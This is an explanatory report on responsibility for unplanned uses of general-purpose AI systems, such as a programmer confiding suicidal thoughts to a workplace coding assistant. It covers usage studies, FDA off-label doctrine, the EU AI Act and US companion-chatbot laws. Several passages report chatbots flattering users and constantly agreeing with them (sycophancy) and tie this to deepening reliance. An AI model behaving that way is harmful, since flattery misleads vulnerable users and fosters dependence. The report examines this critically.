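# Responsibility for Unplanned Uses of General-Purpose AI Systems

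## What an unplanned use is and how common such uses are

A general-purpose AI system is one that can perform many different tasks, including tasks that nobody specified when it was built. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot are the best-known examples, but companies also sell the same technology as office software, programming assistants and components of other firms' products. People use these systems for many purposes that the makers never had in mind. For example, an office worker might ask a productivity tool whether two medicines are safe together, or a student who came for help with an essay might stay to talk about a break-up. Some of these uses carry high stakes, which raises questions about what the makers should have expected, what they are obliged to do once they know, and how much responsibility falls on the business that supplied the product or on the person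 who used it.

Makers of drugs, tools and vehicles have long faced that question. AI makes it harder, because the way a general-purpose system is built reveals so little about what it is for. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares general-purpose systems with task-specific ones, such as those that score credit applicants. Developers of a task-specific system start from the task. They collect past cases with known outcomes, train the system to reproduce those outcomes, and test it on cases they have held back. The test has a clear target and a limited range of inputs, and other people can repeat it. Developers of a general-purpose model have no such task to start from, and train it to predict missing words in text. In learning to do so, the model forms an internal representation of language that is later used for legal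 drafting, debugging or children's stories. The European Union's AI Act accordingly defines such a model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many distinct tasks competently, however its provider brings it to market.

Further training can make the model better at one job, but Wang and colleagues point out that the model still relies on the same broad representation. A model tuned for programming can therefore still discuss grief or drug doses. Nothing in the model itself separates planned uses from unplanned ones, so the distinction depends on what companies chose to design and test.

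### Developer, deployer and user

The developer is the company that trains the model and sets its basic behaviour. The deployer is the company that builds a product on the model or offers it to others; some company documents call it the "operator". The user is the person who sends requests to the system.

One company can be both developer and deployer. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models and also runs Claude.ai, the chatbot through which the public uses them. In other cases, the developer and deployer are different companies. GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share code, runs a platform for coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands by themselves. *AgentLogs* (2026), which presents a dataset of these agents' work, reports that the platform offers third-party agents such as Claude and Codex alongside GitHub's own Copilot agent. A programmer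 who picks Claude there is using Anthropic's model inside GitHub's product. When different companies build and adapt a model, the developer may not know who will adapt it or for what purpose, and the company that adapts it may not know how the developer built it.

Suppose an employer (the deployer) licenses a model from a developer, connects it to the firm's code and offers it to staff as a coding assistant. Four hours into a failing software release, a programmer who opened the assistant to fix a bug tells it that they have been thinking about suicide. The assistant will reply, because the underlying model can converse about anything. The employer wrote instructions about code style and security and did not consider a message like this one. The developer may well have tested the model's replies to suicidal users in its own consumer chatbot, but it did not test them in this product, under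 this employer's instructions, at the end of a long technical session.

### Where unplanned use begins and ends

An unplanned use is one that neither the developer nor the deployer designed or tested the product for, whether or not the use is harmful or forbidden. Planning a birthday party with a coding assistant qualifies, as does the programmer's message.

Whether a use counts as unplanned depends on the product and can change over time. In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. Those tests already covered suicide and self-harm, so a suicidal conversation in ChatGPT is a use that OpenAI tests for, though it doesn't advertise it. The same words typed into an employer's coding assistant are still an unplanned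 use until someone checks how that product responds.

An unplanned use differs from a malfunction, in which a product fails at the job its makers gave it. Coding agents provide many examples of malfunctions. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between programmers and coding agents and found that only 59% of the code the agents produced survived into the versions that programmers saved. In some of the worst-rated sessions, the agent delivered work that had nothing to do with the request. An engineer can recognise these failures because the request sets a standard. The programmer's message at one in the morning sets no such standard, so the assistant can do harm in its reply without violating any specification, even if all the code it writes is flawless.

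Misuse means using a product contrary to its instructions, terms or evident purpose. It may be quite innocent; if the employer's rules reserve the assistant for work, the programmer has misused it. Misuse is malicious when the user also intends harm, as when someone asks a model for help with a fraud. A company tries to withhold help from a malicious user, but the programmer needs help, and simply refusing because the tool is for code could make the night worse.

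A newly discovered capability is something a model can do that its developer did not know it could do. Researchers may discover one in a laboratory before any customer has used it. Every developer of a chatbot knows that its models can converse sympathetically, so the programmer's case involved no new capability. Nobody had planned where and when the model would use the one it had. New capabilities make new unplanned uses possible, but a developer looks for capabilities by probing the model and learns about uses by finding out what people do with products.

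### How a task tool becomes a confidant

People who confide in a chatbot often did not plan to. Relational drift is the gradual change of a chatbot's role from task tool to adviser or confidant. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Data & Society Research Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, is the most detailed account of it. The term comes from Wei (2026), who lists it among eight kinds of drift in prolonged chatbot use.

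The study followed eighteen adults in the United States who already used chatbots at least once a week for their mental or emotional health. The researchers recruited them through flyers, a TikTok video and professional and community networks, and chose them for variety in age, gender and ethnicity. Over six months, all eighteen gave a first interview, eight kept a diary for four weeks, seven took part in two focus groups, and eight gave exit interviews. The diary keepers recorded, soon after each exchange, why they had turned to the chatbot and what had happened. The study was also open to users of products built for mental health, but every participant used a general-purpose chatbot.

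Most participants had started using the chatbot for tasks such as work or school assignments, planning and looking things up. Later they asked it about relationships, vented to it and even used it to diagnose themselves. One participant could not remember how this had begun, and noticed it only when wondering why a conversation had been so upsetting. A remote employee with few contacts described Claude as a "pseudo friend". Diary sessions lasted from fifteen minutes to four hours, and some took place during work shifts with the chatbot open in the background. Participants disclosed diagnoses, traumas and money troubles, often while ostensibly using the chatbot for something else, much as the programmer does.

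Their reasons were mostly practical. Several had lost insurance or faced months-long waiting lists, and one could not pay $200 for therapy. Others had friends but did not want to tire them. People used the chatbot when a therapist was unavailable, and they kept talking to it because it tended to agree with them and end each reply with another question. Some participants gave it written instructions to stop flattering them.

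Vecchione and colleagues' study of eighteen people is enough to establish that relational drift happens and to describe its stages as users experience them, but not to estimate how common it is. The researchers recruited people who had already come to use chatbots emotionally, so the sample included nobody who had spent years using one to write reports without telling it anything personal. The interviews would be much the same whether one task user in ten thousand drifted or one in three. Participants also described the early stages from memory, because the diaries started after the drift had taken place. The researchers blame design features such as constant validation for deepening people's reliance, and the participants' accounts make that plausible, but the study had no comparison group using a chatbot without those features. The researchers call their sample small and self-selected,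 and disclose that they began from the view that existing AI governance was inadequate for such uses. The intake screening also excluded anyone in acute distress, which limits how far the findings apply to the programmer's case.

Other work supports the general pattern but does not measure it much better. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that emotional support is becoming a common by-product of ordinary work with general-purpose AI, and that the process reinforces itself because people who find the support good come to expect more of AI and turn to other people less. It cites a nationally representative US survey in which about a quarter of users said they had turned to AI for emotional support. That figure does not separate users who set out to get emotional support from those who came to it while using AI for something else.

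### What the large usage studies counted

Companies that run chatbots can count uses that interviewers cannot. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed a random sample of 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's assistant Copilot, about 144,000 a day from 7 January to 25 September 2025. Automated classifiers assigned each conversation one of thirty topics and one of eleven intents, such as searching for information or getting advice, without any person reading the text.

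On phones, "Health and Fitness" was the most frequent topic at every hour and in every month. On desktop computers, "Work and Career" led from eight in the morning to five in the afternoon. The nature of the conversations changed late in the evening. In June, "Personal Growth and Wellness", the category that includes mental health, became one of the ten most frequent desktop topics. Advice was the second most common intent overall.

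These ranks don't show how large each topic's share was. The first of the thirty topics could account for 40% of conversations or for 6%. The advice category is also broad. It includes feedback and brainstorming as well as emotional support, so its second place doesn't show how many people were confiding in Copilot.

It is also unclear whether health questions are an unplanned use of Copilot. Microsoft formed a consumer health team in November 2024, before the sampling began, and has since connected Copilot to directories of American doctors. In Microsoft's announcement of the usage study, Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025) called the product a "trusted advisor" and a "vital companion". Yet the company's later health analysis, *Health Check* by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, ends with a notice that Copilot is not intended to diagnose or treat disease. These publications show fairly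 clearly how people use Copilot but are less clear about what Microsoft planned for it.

The health analysis covers more than half a million conversations about health and wellbeing in January 2026. About 40% of the questions were general ones about symptoms, conditions and treatments, and 10.9% asked Copilot to interpret symptoms or test results. In nearly one in five conversations, people described their own symptoms, results or conditions. Questions about emotions and wellbeing made up 3.4% of health queries in the morning and daytime, 4.3% in the evening and 5.2% at night, and they were 75% more common on phones than on desktops. Tolmachev and colleagues also found more questions about symptoms at night and suggest that people turn to AI when they cannot reach a clinician, a pharmacist or a friend. This explanation fits what the Data & Society participants said about themselves, although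 the share of these questions could also rise partly because people ask fewer other health questions at night.

Anthropic studied emotional use directly in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), which drew on about 4.5 million conversations from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai between 6 and 18 April 2025. Anthropic used an automated classifier to remove requests to produce content, such as stories or advertisements, and then identified what it calls affective conversations. These are personal exchanges in at least one of six categories: interpersonal advice, coaching, psychotherapy or counselling, companionship, romantic roleplay and sexual roleplay. About 131,000 conversations, or 2.9% of the total, were affective. Most of them concerned interpersonal advice and coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

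In the same publication Anthropic wrote that Claude is "not designed for emotional support and connection", so by the company's own description of its product, these conversations are closer to unplanned use than Microsoft's health questions are. The study also found that in longer conversations, coaching or counselling occasionally drifted into companionship, though that was not why the person had come. Anthropic did not report how often this happened, and because it did not follow individual users over time, it could not have detected a change that took weeks. In April 2026 it published a related study of personal guidance.

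Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes a check of the classifier behind the 2.9% figure. Three people labelled 100 conversations by hand, all from users who had agreed to share them. Their labels for the type of conversation matched the classifier's in 84.3% of cases. That is reasonable agreement for a category with unclear boundaries, but small error rates matter more when the category is rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 1% of ordinary conversations, those errors would make up about a third of the 2.9%. The classifier can also miss relevant conversations, since a single despairing sentence in a four-hour debugging session might not affect the label for the whole session.

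### Why the percentages do not line up

The studies counted different things, so their figures are less comparable than they look and don't establish that emotional use runs at a few per cent everywhere. Anthropic did describe its result as in line with earlier findings on ChatGPT.

How common a use appears depends most on the unit counted. If ten people each send a hundred messages in a week and one of them writes two messages about suicide, then one user in ten has written about suicide, but only one message in five hundred is about it. Similarly, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. Anthropic reports a share of conversations, which is a third measure. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University digest of ChatGPT research, puts relationships and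 personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, but nobody can convert that into a share of conversations or people without knowing how the messages were spread among them.

The two percentages are also shares of different totals, and the companies define their categories differently. Microsoft's 5.2% is a share of health queries at night, not of all Copilot queries. Anthropic deliberately excluded requests for medical information, so the office worker's question about two medicines would not count toward its 2.9%, though it would fall into Microsoft's leading category on phones.

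| Source | What it counted | Out of what | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolmachev and colleagues | queries about emotions and wellbeing | health queries to Copilot, January 2026 | 3.4% by day, 5.2% at night |
| Anthropic | affective conversations | Claude.ai Free and Pro conversations, April 2025 | 2.9% |
| UNU | messages on relationships and personal reflection | ChatGPT messages | 1.9% |
| OpenAI | users with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | ChatGPT users active in a given week, 2025 | 0.15% |
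| *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* | people who had turned to AI for emotional support | AI users in a US survey | about 25% |

Product design also affects these numbers, so a use can be rare because few people want it or because the product discourages it. Romantic and sexual roleplay makes up less than 0.1% of Claude.ai conversations, which Anthropic attributes to training that discourages it. Anthropic warns that usage may look very different on products built for companionship.

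None of these studies counted unplanned uses directly. They sorted conversations by subject, and whether a subject is planned depends on the product. They also did not count how many people started using a system for a task and kept using it for something else.

### Why small shares still matter

OpenAI's October 2025 publication gives the clearest sense of scale. OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The publication does not say how many users that makes. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, a column in a technology newsletter, supplied the missing number, more than 800 million people a week. The multiplication is short:

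0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people with signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week

0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week

With about 1.2 million suicidal users a week, a reply that goes wrong for one in a hundred of them goes wrong for 12,000 people. A product manager might still reasonably leave this use out of the plan for the next release, because it makes up only 0.15% on a chart of uses.

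The user base has since grown to more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and more than one billion in September, according to its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The February update gave no new rate of distress, and the October 2025 rates appear to be the latest OpenAI has published. If the October rate still held, it would now mean at least 1.5 million people a week. It is unknown whether it does, because OpenAI has since changed its models and drawn in new users. OpenAI also warned in October 2025 that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

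These figures are also rough. OpenAI compares its detection to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. A rate of 0.15% is 1,500 people in every million users, and if the detector wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, about 1,000 of those 1,500 would be mistakes. However, the count covers only explicit indicators, so it leaves out people who hinted, as well as those the detector missed. The three groups can't be added together because they overlap. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total either, since the same person may be counted in many weeks.

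The 1.2 million figure counts people in distress who were using ChatGPT, not people ChatGPT harmed. It includes people who opened the chatbot to talk about suicide as well as any who began with an unrelated task, such as a spreadsheet. The figure still matters for unplanned use because, when hundreds of millions of people use a product, a use that looks negligible as a percentage can involve more people in a week than most health services see in a year.

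### The missing evidence on coding and workplace assistants

There is very little direct evidence about the programmer's own situation. Researchers have begun to collect records of coding agents at work, but they did so to study code.

Baumann and colleagues have the richest dataset, with more than 229,000 prompts from over 700 software projects. They sorted the prompts by intent into creating code, refactoring, debugging, understanding code, setting up connections, handling versions, testing, and "other". They had no category for personal or emotional talk. The "other" group holds 31.5% of prompts, but it includes everything that missed the seven programming labels, so its size is not evidence of confessions. Confessions are also unlikely because the developers had chosen to install a tool that logs their sessions to public repositories, and few people would tell an assistant about suicidal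 thoughts in a transcript that strangers can read.

Other collections are no better for this purpose. Of those that *AgentLogs* reviews, one holds the finished code changes but no logs of how the agents made them. Another, drawn from assistants on developers' own machines, removes the prompts before release, which protects the programmers' privacy but also removes the only part of the record where a personal message would appear. *AgentLogs* does supply logs at scale, but they come from a setting where people assign the agent an issue or call on it in a comment on a code change, and people are unlikely to confide in an agent there.

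Surveys and observational studies have covered related topics. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) examined programmers' emotions and found that many who used AI help felt guilty about relying on it, and some of them felt their success was undeserved. The study did not measure what programmers told the assistant. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed practitioners about productivity, learning and changes in how they work; 42 of 57 said the tools had transformed how they develop software.

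The large usage studies don't cover enterprise accounts. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded all enterprise traffic and everyone who had signed in with a commercial or educational account. Anthropic's sample came from Free and Pro accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* is a regularly updated record of ChatGPT use, and its October 2026 edition runs to September of that year. It leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

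Consumer figures are not a reliable guide to how often employees confide in an employer's coding tool. Applying the ChatGPT rate to an employer with 2,000 programmers gives three people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent, but no evidence shows that the rate holds in that setting. Employees may hold back because they suspect that the employer can read the logs, or because they have a private chatbot on their phone. They may equally say more to a tool that is already open at one in the morning. The participant in the Data & Society study who made a pseudo friend of Claude was a remote employee, which shows that working life can be lonely enough for this, but the study does not establish that such conversations take place in an employer's coding tool, let alone how often.

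So developers and deployers of coding assistants have no published basis for calling the programmer's case either common or negligible. The companies that run these products and the employers who buy them have logs that could settle the question.

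## Intended purpose and who decides what a system is for

Regulators often decide which rules apply to a product by its intended purpose, which the maker sets through design, instructions, marketing and other statements. A latex glove sold for washing dishes is a household article, but the same glove sold for surgery is a medical device and has to meet stricter rules. This method is hard to apply to a general-purpose AI system because the company writes the instructions and marketing, but users decide what to ask. American drug law may offer guidance, since it has dealt for decades with products that people use for something other than their stated purpose.

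### What a drug approval covers

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective for its intended uses. The FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* explains that "safe" means the drug's benefits for a particular use outweigh its potential risks. The FDA therefore approves a drug for particular uses, and doctors can learn from the approved labelling which conditions the drug treats, how to give it and what the risks are.

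Off-label use is the use of an approved product for a purpose its approval does not cover, such as giving a drug approved for one cancer to a patient with another. The FDA also counts giving a different dose, or a liquid instead of a capsule, as off-label use. Doctors may generally do this when they judge it right for the patient, for example when no approved drug exists for the disease or the patient has tried every approved drug. The Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* explains that doctors have this freedom because the FDA regulates drugs but has traditionally not regulated the practice of medicine. More than half of drug use in oncology is off-label, so the practice is often ordinary good care.

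A doctor may prescribe the drug for the second cancer, but a manufacturer that advertises it for that cancer risks a charge of selling a misbranded or unapproved drug. The manufacturer's intended uses must generally match the approved ones, and a legal analysis on JD Supra explains that the FDA relies on intended use when it enforces the law against off-label promotion. The FDA lets companies share some scientific information about unapproved uses with doctors. It has refused to exempt all such exchange because companies might then promote new uses based on incomplete or flawed data.

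### How the FDA proves what a maker intended

A rule based on intent would be easy to evade if only the maker's stated intent counted. The FDA therefore relies on objective intent, which it infers from what a company does as well as what it says. Its final rule (Federal Register, 2021) lists a company's statements, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances of its distribution as possible evidence. In one of the criminal cases the agency cites, the judge told jurors to consider what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended, based on all the relevant information.

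Courts can look beyond a product's label to decide its intended use. In *United States v. Travia*, people sold balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert. They had no need to label or advertise them, and the court thought the missing label might even strengthen the evidence of intent. In *United States v. Carlson*, a Minnesota shop sold synthetic marijuana as incense marked "not for human consumption", knowing that its customers bought it to consume, and a jury convicted the defendants. In another case, a glove manufacturer argued that it didn't intend its gloves for medical procedures. The court found that they were medical devices because the manufacturer's only customer bought them solely for medical procedures, and the cornstarch stored with them was a type used only with medical gloves.

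A product's design can also be evidence of what its maker intends it for. The FDA's examples include a stent (a small tube that holds a vessel open) whose size suits a different use from the one its maker claims. Commenters objected that using design as evidence would discourage companies from making products with several possible uses. The FDA disagreed and pointed to software, where a company may build in a function, lock it, and seek clearance only when it wants to unlock it.

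### What knowledge of an unapproved use proves

Drug companies usually know a lot about how doctors use their products. Under the older regulations, a manufacturer that knew of an unapproved use had to supply adequate labelling for it. The FDA proposed deleting that requirement in 2015. In 2017 it issued a rule that would have replaced the requirement with a test based on "the totality of the evidence", but it postponed the rule after industry groups petitioned against it, and the 2017 wording never took effect. Under the rule that took effect on 1 September 2021, the FDA does not regard a firm as intending a new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers prescribe or use the product that way.

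One commenter asked the FDA to remove the word "solely" because it implies that a company's knowledge of an off-label use can still count in combination with other evidence. The FDA kept the word for that reason. If a company knows about an off-label use and also designs a version of its product to suit it, a court may weigh both facts together.

If a company learns of an unapproved use and sends doctors specific safety information to reduce the risk to those patients, the FDA does not consider this relevant to intent. A company can therefore make an unapproved use safer without being treated as intending it. This matters for AI because a developer might otherwise hesitate to prepare for a use it does not want to endorse.

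The protection for knowledge is narrow, though. It covers use by health care providers, and a footnote in the Federal Register notice limits it to products already lawfully marketed as medical products for at least one use. A seller whose product has no approved use is not protected. In *United States v. Johnson*, a man sold the active ingredient of some cough suppressants for recreational use, and five customers died in four months. The appeal court upheld his 77-month sentence, noting that he had known more customers were likely to die and had kept selling.

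### Where the comparison with medicine fails

"Off-label" is a useful term for use outside a product's stated purpose, such as a programmer confiding in a coding assistant, but it fails in several ways as a guide to responsibility.

Off-label prescribing is tolerable because a trained and licensed person weighs the risks for one patient and answers for the decision. Nobody does this for a chatbot's user. The suicidal programmer at one in the morning has to weigh the risks alone. The office worker may be asking the productivity tool about two medicines because no pharmacist is available.

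Chatbots also have no equivalent of a drug's approved indication, the condition a regulator has approved it to treat. No agency has certified ChatGPT for writing essays, so using it to talk about grief does not depart from any official purpose. The only baseline is the company's own description of its product, which the company can change at any time.

A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label knows from trials how it behaved in patients with the original disease, including its side effects and the doses they tolerated. Some of that knowledge carries over to the new use. A model's high score on programming tests gives no comparable information about how it will answer someone who mentions suicide. Developers test for some of these conversations, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but they choose the tests and the passing mark themselves.

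A developer can't use the 2021 rule as a defence. The argument that knowing about a use isn't the same as intending it works for a drug company because a professional stands between the product and the patient, and because the FDA has already reviewed the product for some use. Neither is true of a chatbot company. The doctrine's practice of inferring purpose from conduct does transfer, which is less comfortable for developers.

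Inferring intent from design needs care with general-purpose systems. A stent's size suggests which vessel it is for, but a language model can be used for nearly anything. If capability alone proved intent, every developer would intend every use of its model, including criminal uses. Users also don't have to unlock a separate function to talk about heartbreak, because that ability comes with the ability to explain an error message. Marketing, product features and how a company handles a use it has noticed are better evidence of intent than what the model can do.

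### The AI Act's purpose test

The European Union's AI Act gives the maker more say. Article 3 defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the instructions, the promotional and sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The definition doesn't mention how customers actually use the system, but it does include marketing, so a provider cannot advertise a chatbot for ranking job applicants and then disclaim that purpose in the small print.

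The provider's duties then depend largely on this purpose. The Act's heaviest duties, including risk management, documentation and human oversight, apply to high-risk systems. These include systems intended for listed purposes, such as selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and grading students, as well as AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act also requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only for systems already classed as high-risk because of their purpose.

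Article 25 deals with companies that later change a system's purpose. Suppose the employer in the programmer example uses its licensed assistant to rank job applicants. The original system was not high-risk and the new use is, so the employer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The article expressly covers general-purpose AI systems. Similarly, under American drug regulation, a distributor that intends a product for uses its supplier did not intend must supply adequate labelling for them.

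The original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate with the new provider and give it the information and technical access it needs. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in a developer's terms can therefore relieve it of the duty to hand over documentation, even if it has good reason to expect that some customers will ignore that sentence.

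It is less clear how Article 25 applies to casual use. An employer that builds a recruitment tool has plainly changed the purpose. A manager who pastes three CVs into a general chatbot and asks which is best has used it for something on the high-risk list, but has not published new instructions or offered anybody a new product. If that counts as changing the purpose, thousands of small firms could become providers without noticing. Otherwise, the rules would cover ranking candidates with a recruitment tool but not ranking the same candidates informally with a chatbot.

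The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models address the related question of when a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, regardless of the modification's purpose. An employer can turn a model into a recruitment tool with a page of written instructions and almost no computing power, so it would remain far below this threshold but still become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25.

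The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay makes no difference to the programmer, because emotional support is not on the high-risk list. Even if an employer openly relabelled its coding assistant as a staff counsellor, that would not trigger Article 25 unless its claims made the product a medical device.

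### Companion laws and their workplace exclusions

American states have come closer to addressing the programmer's situation by regulating companion chatbots. Small differences in the wording of these laws determine whether they cover the coding assistant.

New York acted first, in its 2025 budget. Its law applies to AI companions, which are systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect and address users' suicidal thoughts. The definition excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed for providing efficiency improvements or, research or technical assistance" and those "used by a business entity solely for internal purposes or employee productivity".

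The employer's coding assistant falls outside New York's law for three separate reasons. Nobody designed it to simulate a relationship, its vendor markets it for technical assistance, and the employer uses it for productivity. What the programmer types doesn't change this, because both exclusions depend on what companies do with the system. New York's test is in effect an intended-purpose test, with the same strength and weakness as the European one. A vendor can tell in advance whether the law applies, but the law does not protect a person in crisis if the product was sold for something else.

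Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, a companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by being able to sustain a relationship across several interactions. The definition does not require the maker to have designed or advertised the system for companionship. The law firm ZwillGen contrasts this with the AI Act's reliance on intended purpose and concludes that SB 243 probably covers most general-purpose language models on the market. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature, however, distinguishes general-use models such as ChatGPT and Gemini from products like Replika that companies explicitly market as companions. A court could use that passage to read the definition more narrowly, although the statute still refers to what a system is capable of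 doing.

SB 243 also excludes workplace tools if the bot is "used only for" "technical assistance", "internal research", customer service, "a business' operational purposes" or "productivity and analysis related to source information". In *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*, the law firm Crowell & Moring emphasizes "only" and warns that the exclusion is open to interpretation when a chatbot is also used for other purposes.

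The programmer's message is such a case, and the statute can be read in two ways. If "used" refers to the employer's use, the assistant serves only technical assistance and operational purposes, and the exclusion holds regardless of what one employee types. If it refers to what people do with the tool, the assistant stopped being "used only for" technical assistance when the programmer mentioned suicide. Its operator would then need a protocol for such conversations, including a referral to a crisis line, and would have to publish the details, provided the assistant also meets the definition of a companion chatbot. That might depend on whether it remembers earlier sessions.

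Both readings have problems. Under the employer's reading, someone who needs the law's protection loses it because the tool was meant for work. Under the actual-use reading, an operator might lose the exclusion because of a conversation it never saw, and it could not know beforehand whether the exclusion applied. A cautious vendor would have to assume that some employee will confide in the product, so it would write the protocol anyway. That is a modest burden and probably a good outcome, but the exclusion would then apply to very little.

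The neighbouring exclusion for video games covers only game bots that cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a dialogue on topics unrelated to the game. The legislature could have written a similar condition for workplace tools but did not. This favours the employer's reading, since a coding assistant can qualify even if it is capable of personal talk. But the word "only" in the workplace exclusion must have some effect, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts that companies with general-purpose products will face continuing uncertainty about whether they are covered.

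Anyone injured by a violation can sue the operator for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. California has since added further laws on children's internet use, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*), but protections for children would not help an adult programmer.

### The case for dropping the companion category

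The Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), a Virginia legislative commission, studied two chatbot bills that the state's General Assembly had referred to it. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report published in August, the commission concluded that the distinction between AI companions and chatbots that people happen to use for companionship is not meaningful for policy. It attributed the risks to the underlying language models and to design features found in every type of product, such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user when it should not.

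The best evidence for this position is that people often use general-purpose systems for companionship and emotional support. In a 2025 British survey of teenagers that the commission cites, 79% had used an AI companion, and the one they preferred was ChatGPT. The UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used products marketed for companionship, so a law limited to those products would miss nearly all of these people.

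The same report contains evidence that the category does matter. In a 2025 study, researchers simulated adolescents in crisis and tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 general-purpose assistants. The general-purpose assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the companions. The assistants referred the user to specific resources in 73.3% of cases, compared with 11.1% for the companions. A regulator that can afford to inspect only a few products would do well to start with the companions.

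The commission can still be right about coverage, because a safer product can account for more bad outcomes if many more people use it. Suppose 100 people seek emotional support, 95 from general-purpose chatbots and 5 from companions, in line with the British figure. If the general-purpose chatbots failed 20% of the time, they would give 19 poor responses. The companions, failing 77.8% of the time, would give about 4. General-purpose chatbots would have to fail less than about 4% of the time before companions accounted for more of the harm. This is only a rough illustration, because the numbers come from different countries and age groups and the crises were simulated.

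JCOTS acknowledges that research has mostly found correlations between design features and harm, with little evidence of causation at the population level. It argues for acting anyway because of the severity of individual cases and the slow response to social media.

The commission's proposal for exemptions bears directly on the programmer. Both Virginia bills would have exempted the employer's assistant. House Bill 635 defined companions narrowly and excluded bots used only for internal purposes or employee productivity. Senate Bill 796 used a definition broad enough to cover general-purpose chatbots but also exempted internal workplace tools. The commission suggests replacing exemptions for particular uses with exemptions for operators that demonstrate safeguards in a risk assessment or restrict the product's structure, for instance so that nobody can use it for more than three hours continuously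 or return to a conversation it remembers.

The structural route, which limits time and memory, suits a coding assistant badly. A programmer four hours into a failing release would lose the tool mid-repair, and an assistant that forgets the project overnight is much less useful. These limits may slow the growth of a relationship, but they don't ensure a good reply to a first message about suicide, which can come in the tenth minute. The risk assessment is the better option here because somebody would have to find out how the assistant responds before claiming the exemption. Its value depends on who checks the work, and the commission acknowledges that Virginia has no oversight agency with the technical expertise to do it.

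| Rule | What decides coverage | The employer's coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | the purpose in the provider's instructions, marketing and documents | outside, since emotional support is not a listed purpose |
| New York's companion law | what companies design, market and use the system for | excluded |
| California's SB 243 | what the system can do, then what it is "used only for" | open to dispute |
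| Virginia's HB 635 and SB 796, as proposed | how the system converses, with exemptions for workplace use | exempt |
| JCOTS proposal | demonstrated safeguards or structural limits | covered unless it earns an exemption |

### When a developer adopts an unplanned use

Makers can also change a product's purpose. A company may notice that people use its product for something unexpected, and then advertise that use or build a product around it. By doing so, the company adopts the use and can no longer describe it as only the users' choice. Two launches in January 2026 are examples.

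That month OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and data from services such as Apple Health. The company reported that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. It also said the product was meant to support medical care and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

OpenAI began to adopt health questions as a use of ChatGPT before it launched ChatGPT Health. In May 2025 it published HealthBench, a test it built with physicians to measure how well models answer health questions. By the FDA's reasoning about warnings, this testing need not count as adoption, since a careful company would test a common and risky use whether or not it wanted the business. But in August 2025 OpenAI promoted GPT-5 as its best model yet for health-related questions, and that marketing made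 them part of what the company offered ChatGPT for. ChatGPT Health later added a name and features for that use.

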